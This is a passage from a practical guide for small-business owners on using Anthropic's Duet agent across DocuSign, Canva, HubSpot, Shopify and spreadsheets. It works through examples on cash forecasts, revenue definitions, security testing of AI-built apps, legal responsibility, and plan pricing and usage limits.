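Before signing, Priya should compare the names, price and dates with the emails. She also needs to read the terms on late payment, renewal, cancellation and liability, even though Duet didn't change them. An old template may contain a promise her firm no longer makes.

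The other side may also propose changes. In Anthropic's sample brief, for example, Northfield wants 60 days to pay under its $410,000 renewal. If the contract covers a year of equal monthly invoices and currently allows 30 days, the café owner would be waiting for about $34,000 more at any time. Duet's summary might mention the payment term but leave out a change to who pays for damage, so the owner should read each change in the marked-up contract.

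Duet could also help after a contract is signed. Microsoft's *Docusign MCP Demo (Preview)* describes a DocuSign connection that can find renewal dates and key obligations in agreements. If Priya's contract ends on 3 January 2028 and renews automatically unless she gives 60 days' notice, she has to decide whether to renew by 4 November 2027. She could ask Duet to put that date in her calendar.

Microsoft's page also says that DocuSign's developer accounts never expire and that documents sent from them aren't legally binding. If Claude's connector accepts such an account, an owner could use it to practise with a made-up client.

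### Social posts in Canva

Canva is an online design service. A candle maker launching a $28 candle on 14 January might want five social media posts. Duet needs the product facts, the photos and, ideally, a template with the shop's colours and fonts. It can then write the text, create the designs in Canva and export them as image files.

Duet can create the posts by asking Canva to generate new designs or by autofilling a template, which puts new text and pictures into a fixed layout. Generated designs offer more variety, but the layout and style may differ from one post to the next. Autofill suits a series better because the price and date stay in the same place, where the owner can check them quickly.

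Canva's connector is available to all accounts, including free ones, but some features depend on the user's plan and AI assistant. According to Anthropic's page for the Canva plugin, creating designs in bulk requires Canva Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. A small shop would probably have to make the five posts one at a time.

It is less clear how much Claude can edit in an existing design. In June 2026, Anthropic's catalogue entry for the connector, *Canva*, listed functions for searching, generating, commenting on and exporting designs, but none for editing them. By August, Anthropic was describing a Canva plugin that could change a headline and apply changes suggested in comments. Canva also says its MCP server can edit designs. An owner can test this by asking Duet to change one word in a copy of a design.

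Where editing is available, Claude opens an editing session, makes the changes and then commits them to save them to the design, according to Canva's developer documentation. An exported file shows only committed changes, so if Duet corrects a price from $82 to $28 but doesn't commit the edit, the exported post will still show $82.

Canva's help page describes creating, finding, copying, merging and exporting designs, but doesn't mention publishing them on social media. The candle maker would therefore post the files manually or use another service. This leaves time to check the finished images. Checking only the text in Duet could miss a sentence cut off by the design or last year's photo beside the new price.

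### Follow-ups from HubSpot

HubSpot keeps records of a firm's customers and potential customers. Each potential sale has a record called a deal, which shows the sale's value and progress.

To draft follow-ups, Duet would look for deals with no recent activity, read the notes and emails for each, and write a message based on them. Suppose Priya quoted an accountant's office for cleaning three weeks ago, and her notes say the office manager wanted to renew the lease first. Duet could write a useful follow-up by asking whether the lease is settled, but if it went only by the date of the quote, it might ask why the manager hasn't replied.

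Duet bases the draft on the notes, so if Priya discussed a lower price by phone and didn't record it, Duet may repeat the old one. She should check the recipient, the latest contact and any offer in the message. US law requires commercial emails to include a postal address and a way to opt out, even when the recipient is another business. HubSpot's own marketing emails normally include both, but a message Duet sends through Gmail may not.

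HubSpot was also part of Claude for Small Business, Anthropic's earlier package for apps such as QuickBooks, Canva and DocuSign. In its guide to the package, Zapier describes Claude drafting a welcome email for a new lead and creating the contact's record in HubSpot, but not changing an existing deal. An owner who wants Duet to change deals can check the connector's settings for an update function.

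### Job posts for LinkedIn

Duet can write a job post without a LinkedIn connection. It needs the duties, hours, pay and location, and perhaps an earlier post to follow. The owner edits and publishes the draft.

LinkedIn is not among the 15 services whose logos appear on Duet's product page. Duet might be able to reach the site through its cloud browser, but LinkedIn's user agreement prohibits unauthorized bots. Pasting the text into LinkedIn by hand is safer for the owner's account and takes only a few minutes.

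The owner should mainly check for requirements that Duet added and the owner never mentioned. Posts for office managers often ask for a degree and five years' experience, so Claude may include both. If the last manager did the job well without a degree, requiring one would turn away good applicants. The owner can ask Duet to list the duty that makes each requirement necessary, then delete any requirement without a clear reason.

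The post also has to match the job. If it offers "flexible hours" but the shop needs someone at 7 a.m. every day, the owner may spend a week interviewing people who can't accept. Some states, including Colorado, also require employers to state the pay range in the post.

### Setting up and running a Shopify shop

A new Shopify shop needs product pages, prices, stock levels, shipping rates, tax settings and a design. Duet could prepare much of this from a spreadsheet and a folder of photos if the Shopify connector has a function for each part. An owner should check the connector's functions before planning a whole shop around Duet.

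Shopify has its own AI tools for building shops. MediaPost's *Shopify Launches Site-Building Tool, Integrates Meta AI Agent* (2026) reports that merchants have been able to set up a shop through a conversation with AI since 1 October. *Shopify unlocks ‘big picture’ design control with new conversational AI tool* (Williams, 2026) describes what appears to be the same tool, Canvas, as a way to keep a shop's brand and design consistent. Canvas may be easier to use than Duet for a first design because the owner can see the shop while changing it.

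A visual Shopify editor inside Claude was still in development on 10 November. Anthropic's list of announcements, *Articles*, doesn't appear to include the editor's release by the end of that month, although it could have been released without an announcement. Like the other interactive views, the editor may not work in Duet even after its release.

In the meantime, the owner can review Duet's work in Shopify. A new shop can stay behind a password until it is ready, and Shopify lets owners preview a changed design before publishing it. A test order is also worthwhile, because a wrong shipping rate may appear only at checkout.

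Once the shop is open, small changes become riskier because customers see them immediately. If Duet lists a $180 coffee grinder at $18 and ten people buy it before anyone notices, the owner has to accept $1,620 less than intended or cancel ten orders. The owner should set price changes to "Needs approval".

### From a signed agreement to a welcome email

Priya could also ask Duet to handle the routine work after a client signs. This table follows the Birch Dental agreement through three apps:

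| Step | App | Priya's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Priya and the dentist sign the agreement | DocuSign | Priya signs it herself |
| Duet finds the completed agreement at a periodic check | DocuSign | None |
| Duet looks up the client's record | HubSpot | None, so a wrong match can spread from here |
| Duet marks the deal as won and enters the price and start date | HubSpot | Only certain if she sets updates to "Needs approval" |
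| Duet drafts a welcome email | Gmail | None |
| Duet sends the email | Gmail | Only certain if she sets sending to "Needs approval" |

Duet should start only when both people have signed. If it reacts to the dentist's signature alone, it could welcome a client whose contract Priya hasn't accepted.

Finding the right record needs the most care. Suppose HubSpot also contains Birch Dental Supplies, a separate company that Priya has quoted $900 a month. If Duet chooses this record, it marks the wrong deal as won and replaces $900 with $1,200. It also takes the email address from that record, so the supply company receives a welcome message with the dentist's price and start date. The dentist receives no welcome message, and because the dentist's deal is still open, Duet may later draft an email asking whether the practice has decided.

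Priya might not notice the mistake on the approval card because "Birch Dental" appears in both names. She can reduce the risk by telling Duet something like "Match the signer's email address to a HubSpot contact, and ask me if there is no exact match." Approving the HubSpot update separately would also give her a chance to catch the error before Duet uses the record for anything else.

If the email has already gone out, Priya should correct both HubSpot deals before asking for a new draft, or Duet could use the wrong record again. She should also look for the mistake in Claude's memory and in any invoice Duet has prepared since.

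### Who answers for a mistake

The business is normally responsible for what it signs and publishes, even if Duet wrote it.

**A wrong contract term.** The federal E-SIGN Act allows an "electronic agent", a program that can act without a person reviewing each step, to help form a contract. The contract can be binding if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. An owner who approves a wrong term can't count on escaping it by blaming Duet. If Priya's contract says $1,020 a month instead of $1,200, she could lose $2,160 over the year. The emails may help her show what both sides agreed, but the cheapest solution is to ask the dentist to sign a correction. A lawyer should read the terms of a large or unusual contract before anyone signs.

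Firms with several employees also need to decide who approves payments and signatures. Digital Matters recommends putting this in a short written rule before anyone joins the waitlist.

**A false advertising claim.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it, whether the advertisement states the claim or implies it. A candle maker whose post promises "60 hours of burn time" should have tested the candle. "Non-toxic" also needs evidence, and a product description that Claude wrote earlier doesn't count.

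Invented praise is another risk. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned fake reviews and testimonials, including ones written by AI. If Duet fills a space in a design with a quotation from "a happy customer", the owner must delete it unless a real customer wrote it. Deleting a false post after publication doesn't correct the claim for people who have already bought the product or shared the image, so the owner may also need to publish a correction and offer refunds.

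The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, says an employer may not publish a job advertisement that discourages people from applying because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex, disability or being 40 or older. It gives "females" and "recent college graduates" as examples of wording that may break the law. Claude might write "young, energetic team" without being told to exclude older people, but the phrase could still discourage a 55-year-old from applying.

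Most of these federal laws apply to employers with at least 15 employees, and the age law applies to those with at least 20. Many states have rules for smaller firms. The owner should describe the work instead of the person, such as by replacing "energetic" with "serves customers on a busy shop floor". Editing the post doesn't bring back people who saw the first version and decided not to apply, so a firm that finds such wording should consider extending the application deadline.

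Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to anyone who gives Claude instructions and sets extra requirements for uses with a higher risk of harm to individuals. An owner should read the extra requirements before using Duet to compare or reject applicants, because this can affect people more directly than drafting a post. Anthropic can suspend or end a user's access if they break the policy.

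## Financial forecasts, dashboards and web apps

When Anthropic launched Duet, it listed financial and sales forecasts, dashboards, prototypes and web apps among the more complex jobs an owner can hand over. A dashboard is a page of charts and key figures drawn from one or more apps, and a prototype is a trial version that shows how something would work. A wrong total in a forecast can be harder to spot than a wrong name in a contract because it can look normal.

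### From raw data to a finished page

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks Duet for a dashboard of the month's sales and costs. The job has five steps, which also apply to a forecast and to most business web apps:

1. **Gather the data.** Duet reads orders from Shopify, card payments from Stripe and bills from QuickBooks. Apps often send long lists one page at a time, so if Duet reads only the first 100 of 340 orders, the sales figure will be far too low.
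2. **Agree on definitions.** "This month" could mean November or the last 30 days. "Sales" could include sales tax or leave it out.
3. **Calculate.** Claude can write spreadsheet formulas or run code, and the owner can inspect both afterwards.
4. **Present.** Duet turns the results into a table, a chart or a page with buttons.
5. **Refresh.** Someone, or some software, has to replace the figures when new orders arrive.

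Mistakes in the first two steps are the hardest to see in the finished page. For example, a chart of 100 orders looks just like a chart of 340. Before Duet builds anything, the owner can ask it to list its sources, the number of records it found in each, and the definitions it plans to use. The owner can then correct a definition in one sentence, whereas a later correction may mean rebuilding several charts.

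### What Duet delivers and whether it updates

Anthropic says that Duet builds a dashboard and shares it when it's done. Finished work appears in Duet's Make tab, but some files also exist elsewhere, and not all of them update with new data.

| Output | Where the owner finds it | Does it update itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Excel file | In Claude, and on any device the owner downloads it to | No |
| Google Sheet | The owner's Google Drive | Formulas recalculate, but someone has to add new data |
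| Dashboard made with Claude Data | In Claude | Yes, as the connected data changes |
| Custom page or tool | In Claude | Only if Claude built it to read the connected apps |
| Web app for customers | With a hosting company | Its records change as people use it |

The table describes Claude's features in general, and Duet may not offer all of them. In the product page's sample conversation, the investor slides are labeled "Updated 5:48 AM" and the meeting notes "Updated 5:52 AM". These labels probably show when Duet last changed each document. If a large refund arrives at nine, the slides may still show the figure from before the refund.

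Claude Data is Anthropic's dashboard feature, which began in October as Claude Dashboards. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) describes how it works. The user asks a question in plain language, and Claude fetches the data, builds the dashboard and keeps it current. Each chart shows when its data was last refreshed. Users can click a number to see the query behind it, which is the exact request Claude sent for the data.

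Anthropic designed the feature mainly for companies that use a data platform such as BigQuery or Snowflake, or keep customer records in Salesforce. It also works with other connectors, but an owner who uses only QuickBooks and Shopify should try a small dashboard before planning a large one.

It isn't clear whether Duet uses Claude Data for its own dashboards. An owner can look for a refresh time and click a number to see whether a query appears. If the dashboard has neither, it's safer to treat it as a snapshot and write the date at the top. The owner could ask for a new version every Monday using the same definitions, although each rebuild counts toward the subscription's limits.

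A dashboard that updates itself can still go out of date when a connection expires. If Duet loses access to Stripe on the 12th, the chart may show card sales falling to zero on the 13th, or it may keep the old total. The time of the last refresh helps the owner tell whether sales fell or the connection broke.

### Excel, Google Sheets and Claude Sheets

A spreadsheet is usually best for a forecast because the owner can see and change the calculations. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, Claude can make Excel financial models with working formulas on every plan.

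A forecast needs working formulas so that its totals update when the owner changes a figure. If the cell for December's profit contains a formula that subtracts costs from sales, the profit falls by $300 when the owner raises the rent figure by $300. If Claude had typed the profit as a plain number, it would stay the same and the forecast would be wrong. The owner can click on a few totals to check that they contain formulas.

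Claude can also create and edit Google Sheets files through a connector, which Anthropic's *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026) announced as a beta on 6 October. This is convenient if a bookkeeper already works in the same spreadsheet, but Duet could overwrite the bookkeeper's figures, so it's better to ask for a new tab or a copy.

A separate add-on puts Claude in a sidebar next to an open Google file, where it can write formulas, build charts and compare a budget with actual spending. By default, it shows each change and waits for approval. An owner could have Duet build the forecast overnight, then open it on a computer and use the sidebar to ask what a formula does.

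Claude Sheets is Anthropic's own spreadsheet. Anthropic's *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026) introduced it on 10 November as a beta on all paid plans. Claude can create a sheet with tabs, formulas and drop-down lists from a single request, and it outlines each new edit so the user can follow the changes. Its functions are still simple, so for more demanding work Anthropic suggests Claude for Excel or exporting the sheet as an Excel or CSV file (a plain table most spreadsheet programs can open).

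It is uncertain whether Duet can create or edit a Claude Sheet, though Duet users have paid plans and so should have Sheets in the regular Claude app. The getting-started guides for Duet and Sheets, both listed in Anthropic's help centre index, *Features and capabilities*, are a good place to look for an update. An owner can also test this by asking Duet for a two-line Claude Sheet. An Excel file works just as well for the forecast below.

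Vonk (2026), in *Claude gets Sheets, Whiteboards and Data*, warns that keeping work in Claude makes it harder to leave. The figures can be exported, but after six months the sheet's history, comments and shared links are in Claude. A monthly Excel copy would reduce this problem for a forecast that the accountant also needs.

### A four-week cash forecast

A cash forecast estimates how much money will be in the bank on a given date. Unlike a profit forecast, it counts money when it arrives or leaves. A firm can make a profit in November and still run out of cash if its customers don't pay until January.

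Suppose a firm has $20,000 in the bank and asks Duet for a forecast of the next four weeks. Duet takes expected payments from QuickBooks and Stripe, bills from QuickBooks, and wages from Gusto. It finds $24,000 in receipts, $20,000 in running costs and $18,000 in payroll:

$20,000 + $24,000 − $20,000 − $18,000 = $6,000

By week, the forecast looks like this:

| Week | Opening cash | Receipts | Running costs | Payroll | Closing cash |
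|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $17,000 |
| 2 | $17,000 | $7,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 |
| 3 | $11,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |

The forecast counts one payment twice, though its arithmetic is correct. A customer has paid a $7,000 invoice by card, and Stripe will send the money to the bank in week 2. Nobody has matched the payment to the invoice, so QuickBooks still shows the invoice as open, and Duet's forecast includes another $7,000 from the same customer in week 3.

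The firm will actually receive $17,000. It will have $8,000 at the end of week 3 instead of $15,000, and it will finish week 4 at minus $1,000. Stripe's fee, which the example leaves out, would make the shortfall slightly larger.

An owner who believes the first forecast might spend $4,000 on a new machine and then be $5,000 short when wages are due. With the correct forecast, the owner has almost four weeks to chase another invoice, delay a purchase or ask the bank for an overdraft.

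Weekly totals can also hide a low point in the middle of a week. In the corrected forecast, week 4 begins with $8,000. If the wages and bills leave the account on Tuesday and customers pay on Friday, the balance will be minus $5,000 for three days. When cash is tight, the owner should ask Duet for a daily forecast.

### Three checks that find the missing $7,000

The $20,000 **opening balance** should match the balance in the bank's own app, minus any uncashed cheques. The QuickBooks balance may be different if someone hasn't entered the latest transactions. This check wouldn't catch the error here, because both copies of the $7,000 are still in the future. But if the card payment had already reached the bank, the owner would see it among the recent deposits and know that the customer wasn't going to pay again.

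**The owner can trace three figures to their source.** Large amounts are the best choice because mistakes in them do the most damage. For example, the owner asks where the $7,000 in week 2 comes from and finds the customer's name on the payment in Stripe. The $8,000 in week 3 comes from QuickBooks, and $7,000 of it is an invoice to the same customer, so the same money has been counted twice.

The third figure could be the $9,000 payroll. If it covers only wages, the firm also owes its share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which would add about $690 to each payroll. After two payrolls, the forecast would be nearly $1,400 too high.

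Changing one assumption can reveal errors in a forecast. In this example, the owner asks, "What if this customer pays us nothing?" Removing the customer's $7,000 payment should lower the final balance by $7,000, to minus $1,000. Instead, it falls by $14,000, to minus $8,000, because the forecast includes the payment twice. If the balance doesn't change, a formula is probably missing.

The same kind of question is also useful after the owner has fixed the error. For example, asking what happens if the largest customer pays two weeks late shows how much the firm depends on that payment.

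Keeping the first version of the forecast is also useful, because after four weeks the owner can compare it line by line with what happened. If receipts came in $3,000 below the forecast, customers may be paying later than their invoices require, and Duet should use their usual payment dates in the next forecast.

### Forecasting sales from a few deals

A sales forecast often multiplies the value of each possible deal by the chance of winning it. Priya, the owner of the cleaning firm, might have three quotes open in HubSpot:

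| Possible contract | Value over a year | Chance of winning | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's office | $14,400 | 80% | $11,520 |
| Gym | $10,800 | 50% | $5,400 |
| Bookshop | $6,000 | 20% | $1,200 |
| Total | $31,200 | | $18,120 |

Duet could report a forecast of $18,120, but no combination of these contracts adds up to that amount. The method works well for a firm with hundreds of deals, where good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Priya has only three contracts. She has a one in five chance of losing the largest and, if the results don't affect each other, an 8% chance of winning none. She should look at what happens in those cases before hiring another cleaner.

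The percentages also need a source. HubSpot can assign a standard percentage to each stage of a deal, which may not reflect Priya's own results. If she won 6 of her last 20 quotes, or 30%, then giving a deal an 80% chance of closing needs a good reason, such as a client who has already agreed by phone.

None of the $18,120 belongs in a four-week cash forecast. Priya would receive the money over a year, and only after she has signed the contracts and done the work.

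### Tests of spreadsheets and financial analysis

Ma, Zhang and colleagues released SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work, in 2024. They collected 912 questions from online Excel forums, along with spreadsheets as untidy as those in real offices. For each question they made several versions of the spreadsheet with different values. A model's solution had to work on all the versions, so it couldn't pass by typing in the right answer for one.

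In September 2025, Microsoft reported that its AI agent in Excel scored 57.2% on SpreadsheetBench, compared with 71.3% for people. Like the older bookkeeping scores, the agent's score is a poor guide to Duet because it came a year before Claude Opus 5.5. But people also got many of the tasks wrong, so an owner who replaces a homemade spreadsheet with Duet's may not be giving up a reliable one.

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested whether models could search official filings, find the right figures and calculate an answer. Its 537 questions were of the kind a financial analyst might receive about publicly listed companies. OpenAI's o3 did best in the original paper, with 46.8% correct at an average cost of $3.79 per question, though this result is also old by now.

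Neither test closely resembles a small firm's cash forecast. The forum questions come with a file that contains the data, and listed companies publish audited accounts. A small firm's records are often incomplete, and Duet has to match a Stripe payment to the QuickBooks invoice for the same money. A model that does well on both tests could still count the $7,000 twice.

Owners can check a spreadsheet with the method behind SpreadsheetBench, by changing an input whose effect they already know and seeing whether the result is right. As with bookkeeping, they can also test Duet on a past month, if it uses only the information available when that month began.

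### Why two apps report different revenue

Two charts on the same dashboard can both have the title "Revenue" and show different amounts without either app having made a mistake. Suppose an online shop had these sales in November, all paid by card:

| Figure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gross sales | Prices of everything ordered | $10,000 |
| Net sales | Minus $600 in discounts and $900 in returns | $8,500 |
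| Total sales | Plus $500 for shipping and $700 in sales tax | $9,700 |
| Money sent to the bank | Minus $300 in card fees | $9,400 |

Shopify reports the first three figures under those names. Stripe shows the payments and the amount it sends to the bank. If Duet uses Shopify's total sales as revenue in one chart and Stripe's payouts in another, the owner will see $9,700 in the first and $9,400 in the second, and may look for a missing $300.

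Total sales would also be a poor measure of how the shop is doing, because the $700 in sales tax belongs to the state and a rise in the tax rate would make revenue appear to grow. Net sales is usually better for comparing months.

Dates cause larger differences. Suppose the sign maker sends a $3,000 invoice in November and the customer pays in December. If QuickBooks counts income by invoice date, the $3,000 is November revenue. Stripe shows the payment in December. A dashboard that adds the two apps' figures together could count the $3,000 in both months.

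In Anthropic's sample conversation, the café owner says a slide is too busy, and Duet splits it into revenue per café and margin per café. Margin is the share of revenue left after costs, so it depends on which costs Duet counts. A café with $50,000 in sales and $38,000 in its own costs has a margin of 24%. If it also covers $3,000 of the head office's costs, the margin is 18%. The conversation doesn't show whether Duet includes those shared costs, which an investor would want to know.

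Claude Data has a beta feature that lets a company's data team certify the queries everyone should use. Charts built on those queries carry a badge, which means they follow the agreed definition, but the underlying records can still be wrong.

A small business without a data team can define its metrics in a skill. One sentence may be enough for revenue: "Revenue means Shopify net sales by order date, without tax or shipping." Duet can then use the same definition in the dashboard, the forecast and the slides. The owner should also ask Duet to put the definition under each chart so a bookkeeper or lender can see it.

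### Sharing a dashboard

Claude Data can share live results with colleagues who have no access to the app the data comes from. Vonk points out that the app's permissions are then no longer the only control on who sees the information.

An average can reveal what individuals earn when the group is small. If a dashboard shows that a bakery's two bakers earn an average of $3,200 a month, the one who earns $3,000 can work out that the other earns $3,400. Payroll figures for small groups are better left off any page that employees can open.

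Claude Data can also draft a written story or a narrated video about the numbers. Vonk warns that a confident voice explaining a wrong number is more persuasive than the same number in a spreadsheet. Before sending such a video to a lender, the owner should check every figure in it against the dashboard and also check the main ones against the original apps.

### Prototypes and tools for the office

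The bicycle shop's owner might also want a page where customers can book repairs. Duet could start with a prototype that has a calendar, a list of services and some invented bookings, so the owner would lose only an afternoon if the idea failed. The owner can try the prototype and show it to a few regular customers, who might say they want to upload a photo of the damage.

| | Prototype | App that holds customer data |
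|---|---|---|
| Information in it | Invented names and bookings | Real names, phone numbers and addresses |
| Who uses it | The owner and a few testers | Anyone who has the link |
| What a fault can cause | A wasted afternoon | Lost bookings or a data leak |
| What it needs later | Nothing | Backups, updates and someone to fix it |

The two can look identical on screen. The prototype becomes the second kind of app as soon as the owner enters a real customer's details, so testers should use made-up names.

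Claude can make office tools as artifacts, which are documents, pages or small programs that it builds inside the Claude app. Anthropic suggests a project status board or a contract review table. Anthropic's *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026) describes a beta, available since 24 November, that also lets users install artifacts as programs on a Mac or Windows computer. One of its examples is a tracker for orders that have to ship that day, which would suit many small shops.

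An installed app can use Claude and the owner's connectors, and its requests to Claude count towards the plan's usage limits. The app's program updates automatically when someone edits the artifact, but whether an order tracker, for example, shows current orders depends on how it gets its data.

Installed apps have three levels of permission. By default, an app can do only what it could do in a web browser. At the next level, it can request features such as notifications. An app with full computer access can run programs and read, change or delete files without needing approval each time. An order tracker needs notifications at most, so the owner should refuse a request for full access.

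Claude asks for permission again after every update, including the owner's own edits. But if part of the app comes from another website, that part can change without a new request. The feature is part of the Claude desktop app, and Anthropic doesn't say in its description of these permissions that Duet can install anything. An owner would probably have to open the desktop app to install the tracker.

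### Security flaws in AI-written apps

An app can do everything the owner asked for and still be unsafe. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 392 tasks that involved writing the back end of an app, the part that runs on a server and handles the data. They tested whether each program worked, then attacked it. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program in 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

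The software security company Veracode found a similar share in its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. It gave more than 100 models 80 short coding tasks, each of which left room for a well-known security mistake. The models made the mistake in 45% of cases, and newer and larger models did no better than the others. Veracode, which sells tools for finding such flaws, chose tasks where they were likely, so the figure doesn't mean that 45% of all AI-written code is unsafe.

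Evidence from real apps gives a lower figure. In 2025, Matt Palmer and a colleague at Replit examined 1,645 apps built with Lovable, a competing service that turns written requests into web apps. In 170 of them, about 10%, outsiders could get information such as users' names and email addresses. The researchers looked for only one type of flaw, so the other 90% of the apps weren't necessarily safe.

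An owner who uses only the app's buttons would never notice that flaw. In many web apps, the page in the customer's browser requests data directly from a database, and rules in the database control which records each person can see. If the rules are missing, the page may still show customers only their own bookings, but someone who writes their own request can get everyone's.

All three results predate Opus 5.5, which may make these mistakes less often. Even if it does, the owner can only find out whether a particular app is safe by testing it.

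### What to test before customers use an app

An established booking service is often a better choice than a new app because its maker handles security and repairs. An owner who still wants a custom app should ask Duet, before it starts building, which company will host the app, whose name the account will be in and what it will cost each month. The owner needs to be able to reach the app and its data even if they later stop using Duet.

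The owner can carry out these tests without reading any code:

- **Other people's records.** Create two test customers. Sign in as the first, open a booking and copy its web address. Then sign in as the second and paste it. The booking shouldn't open.
- **Staff pages.** Sign out and try the address of the page that lists all repairs. The app should ask for a password.
- **The last free slot.** Have two people book the same time from two phones at once. Only one should receive a confirmation.
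- **Unusual entries.** Try a name with an apostrophe, a date in the past, an empty phone number and a very long message.
- **Interrupted payments.** Press the payment button twice, use the back button and try a test card that the bank declines. Nobody should pay twice or get a confirmed booking without paying.
- **Deletion.** Ask the app to delete a test customer, then check that the person has disappeared from the calendar, the customer list and any exported file.
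- **Recovery.** Delete a test booking and restore it from a backup. A backup that nobody has tried may not work.

Other tests need a developer. Checking the database rules is one, because the Lovable flaw wouldn't show up in any of the tests above. A developer should also look for secret keys in the code that reaches the customer's browser, since anyone can read that code. The server also has to look up prices itself. If it accepts the price the browser sends, a customer could change a $180 repair to $1.

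Asking Claude to review the code in a new conversation is an easy first step and may find some of these problems, but Claude might miss the same things it missed when writing the code. For an app that stores only a name and a repair date, an hour or two of a developer's time could be enough. An app that holds health details or information about children needs a full security review.

The app shouldn't contain card numbers. It can send customers to a checkout page run by Stripe or Shopify, which stores the card details instead. The app still holds other personal information, and every US state has a law that requires businesses to tell people when certain kinds of their data leak, so the owner should collect as little as possible. For example, a repair shop needs a customer's phone number but not their date of birth.

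The tests apply only to the version the owner tested. If Duet later adds a page for loyalty points, it may change the sign-in code or create a new database table without any rules. The owner should have Duet make changes in a test copy with invented customers, and repeat the tests there before replacing the live app.

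## What the work costs and how reliable it is

Anthropic charges nothing extra for Duet during the preview, but somebody still has to read the drafts, trace the figures and correct the mistakes. The owner's time is likely to be worth more than the price of the software.

### Prices and usage limits

Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* lists two tiers of the Max plan, at $100 and $200 a month. Pro costs $20 a month, or $17 a month when paid yearly, according to the blogger swapnoneel123 (2026), who listed the prices in August. tokenkarma.app lists the same monthly prices for June and includes Anthropic's comparison of Pro with the free plan.

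| Plan | Price per month | Usage in one session |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20, or $17 with annual billing | At least 5 times the free plan's at busy hours |
| Max, lower tier | $100 | 5 times Pro's |
| Max, higher tier | $200 | 20 times Pro's |

Each plan has a five-hour session limit and a weekly limit. Duet shares these limits with the regular Claude app and Claude Code, so an owner who spends Monday morning on a spreadsheet in Claude has less left for Duet. Max has a separate weekly limit for the Fable models, which shouldn't affect Duet because Duet runs on Opus 5.5.

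Anthropic doesn't publish the limits as a number of messages or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). As swapnoneel123 points out, any article's exact message count for Pro is a guess. The multiples in the table apply to a single session, and the weekly limit may not rise by as much. A heavy user can stay within every session limit and still reach the weekly limit before the week ends.

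The price after the preview is unknown. Anthropic warns that the reliability of preview features may vary and that it sometimes removes features that don't work out. Canceling a bookkeeper's contract because of Duet's current price would therefore be unwise.

### Which jobs use the most

An agent can use far more of an allowance than a person chatting can. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) explains that a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. ServiceNow and Uber had spent their full-year AI budgets by May. A Duet subscriber who pays a fixed monthly price won't overspend this way, but may run out of usage in the middle of a job.

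Long office tasks are also expensive because they use many tokens. On a set of law, banking and consulting tasks, Claude Fable 5 used about 924,000 tokens on average, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash used 3.1 million.

A reminder about one invoice should use little. These jobs are likely to use much more:

- **Research.** Comparing ten suppliers takes many searches, and Claude has to read the results of each.
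- **Large files.** A document stored in a Claude project counts again whenever a conversation uses it, so a 200-page catalogue is expensive to keep there for the sake of one price list.
- **Websites.** A job in the cloud browser takes more reading than the same job through a connector.
- **Web apps and forecasts.** Claude writes code or formulas, tests them and often has to revise them.

Duet's periodic checks also count toward the weekly limit, even on days when the owner sends no messages. An owner can estimate how much the checks use by comparing the figures on the Usage page in Claude's settings before and after such a day. If a quiet Sunday takes 2% of the weekly limit, the checks and morning briefs use at least 14% a week, and probably more because weekdays bring more messages for Claude to read.

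### When the limit runs out

An owner who reaches the plan's usage limit can wait for it to reset, move to a larger plan or turn on usage credits, which pay for work beyond the plan's allowance. Credits don't make the limits reset sooner, and the owner can turn them off at any time. If Duet can draw on them, its background checks could cost money overnight, so it's safer to try credits with a small amount first. Max subscribers also receive monthly API credits, but these are for running their own apps and agents on Anthropic's developer platform.

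Reaching the limit could also stop the periodic checks. If the weekly allowance runs out on Thursday afternoon and resets on Saturday, Friday's brief may not arrive. It's worth checking the inbox by hand until Saturday.

The weekly limit resets at a fixed time for each account. If it resets on Monday at 9 a.m., Sunday evening is a good time to build a dashboard, because any unused allowance is about to expire. Building it on Monday afternoon could leave too little for the rest of the week.

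### Comparing the cost with the time saved

Suppose a plumber writes 40 payment reminders a month and spends six minutes on each, which takes four hours in total. With Duet, the plumber spends two minutes checking each draft and, if four contain mistakes, another six minutes correcting each of those. That comes to 1 hour 44 minutes, so Duet saves 2 hours 16 minutes. If an hour of the plumber's time is worth $50, the saving is about $113 a month.

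The result depends heavily on the plan and on how long each check takes:

| Plan | Gain with 2 minutes of checking per reminder | Gain with 5 minutes per reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, $20 | $93 | −$7 |
| Max, $100 | $13 | −$87 |
| Max, $200 | −$87 | −$187 |

Five minutes per check is realistic if the plumber has to open QuickBooks, Stripe and the email thread for every reminder. At that speed, Duet saves only 16 minutes a month, worth about $13. The plumber could shorten the checks by asking Duet to put the invoice date, the latest payment and the customer's last message beside each draft, but would still need to compare some drafts with the original records.

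Mistakes that get past the check also reduce the gain. If one badly judged reminder every six months loses a $400 job, the average loss is about $67 a month, and the gain on Pro falls from $93 to $27. But an owner who would otherwise forget to chase invoices may gain much more from Duet than the value of the minutes saved, because the reminders bring in money.

For someone who already pays for Pro, Duet adds no cost during the preview unless it uses up the allowance and forces an upgrade. Moving from Pro to the lower Max tier costs an extra $80 a month. If the user's time is worth $50 an hour, the larger plan has to save at least 1 hour 36 minutes a month more than Pro does to cover the difference.

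### Accounts from people who have used Duet

Few people have published detailed accounts of using Duet, probably because of the waitlist. Apart from the test by The Verge's reporter, the fullest is *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (2026), a blog post that a user named Nathan published on fig.blue eight days after the launch.

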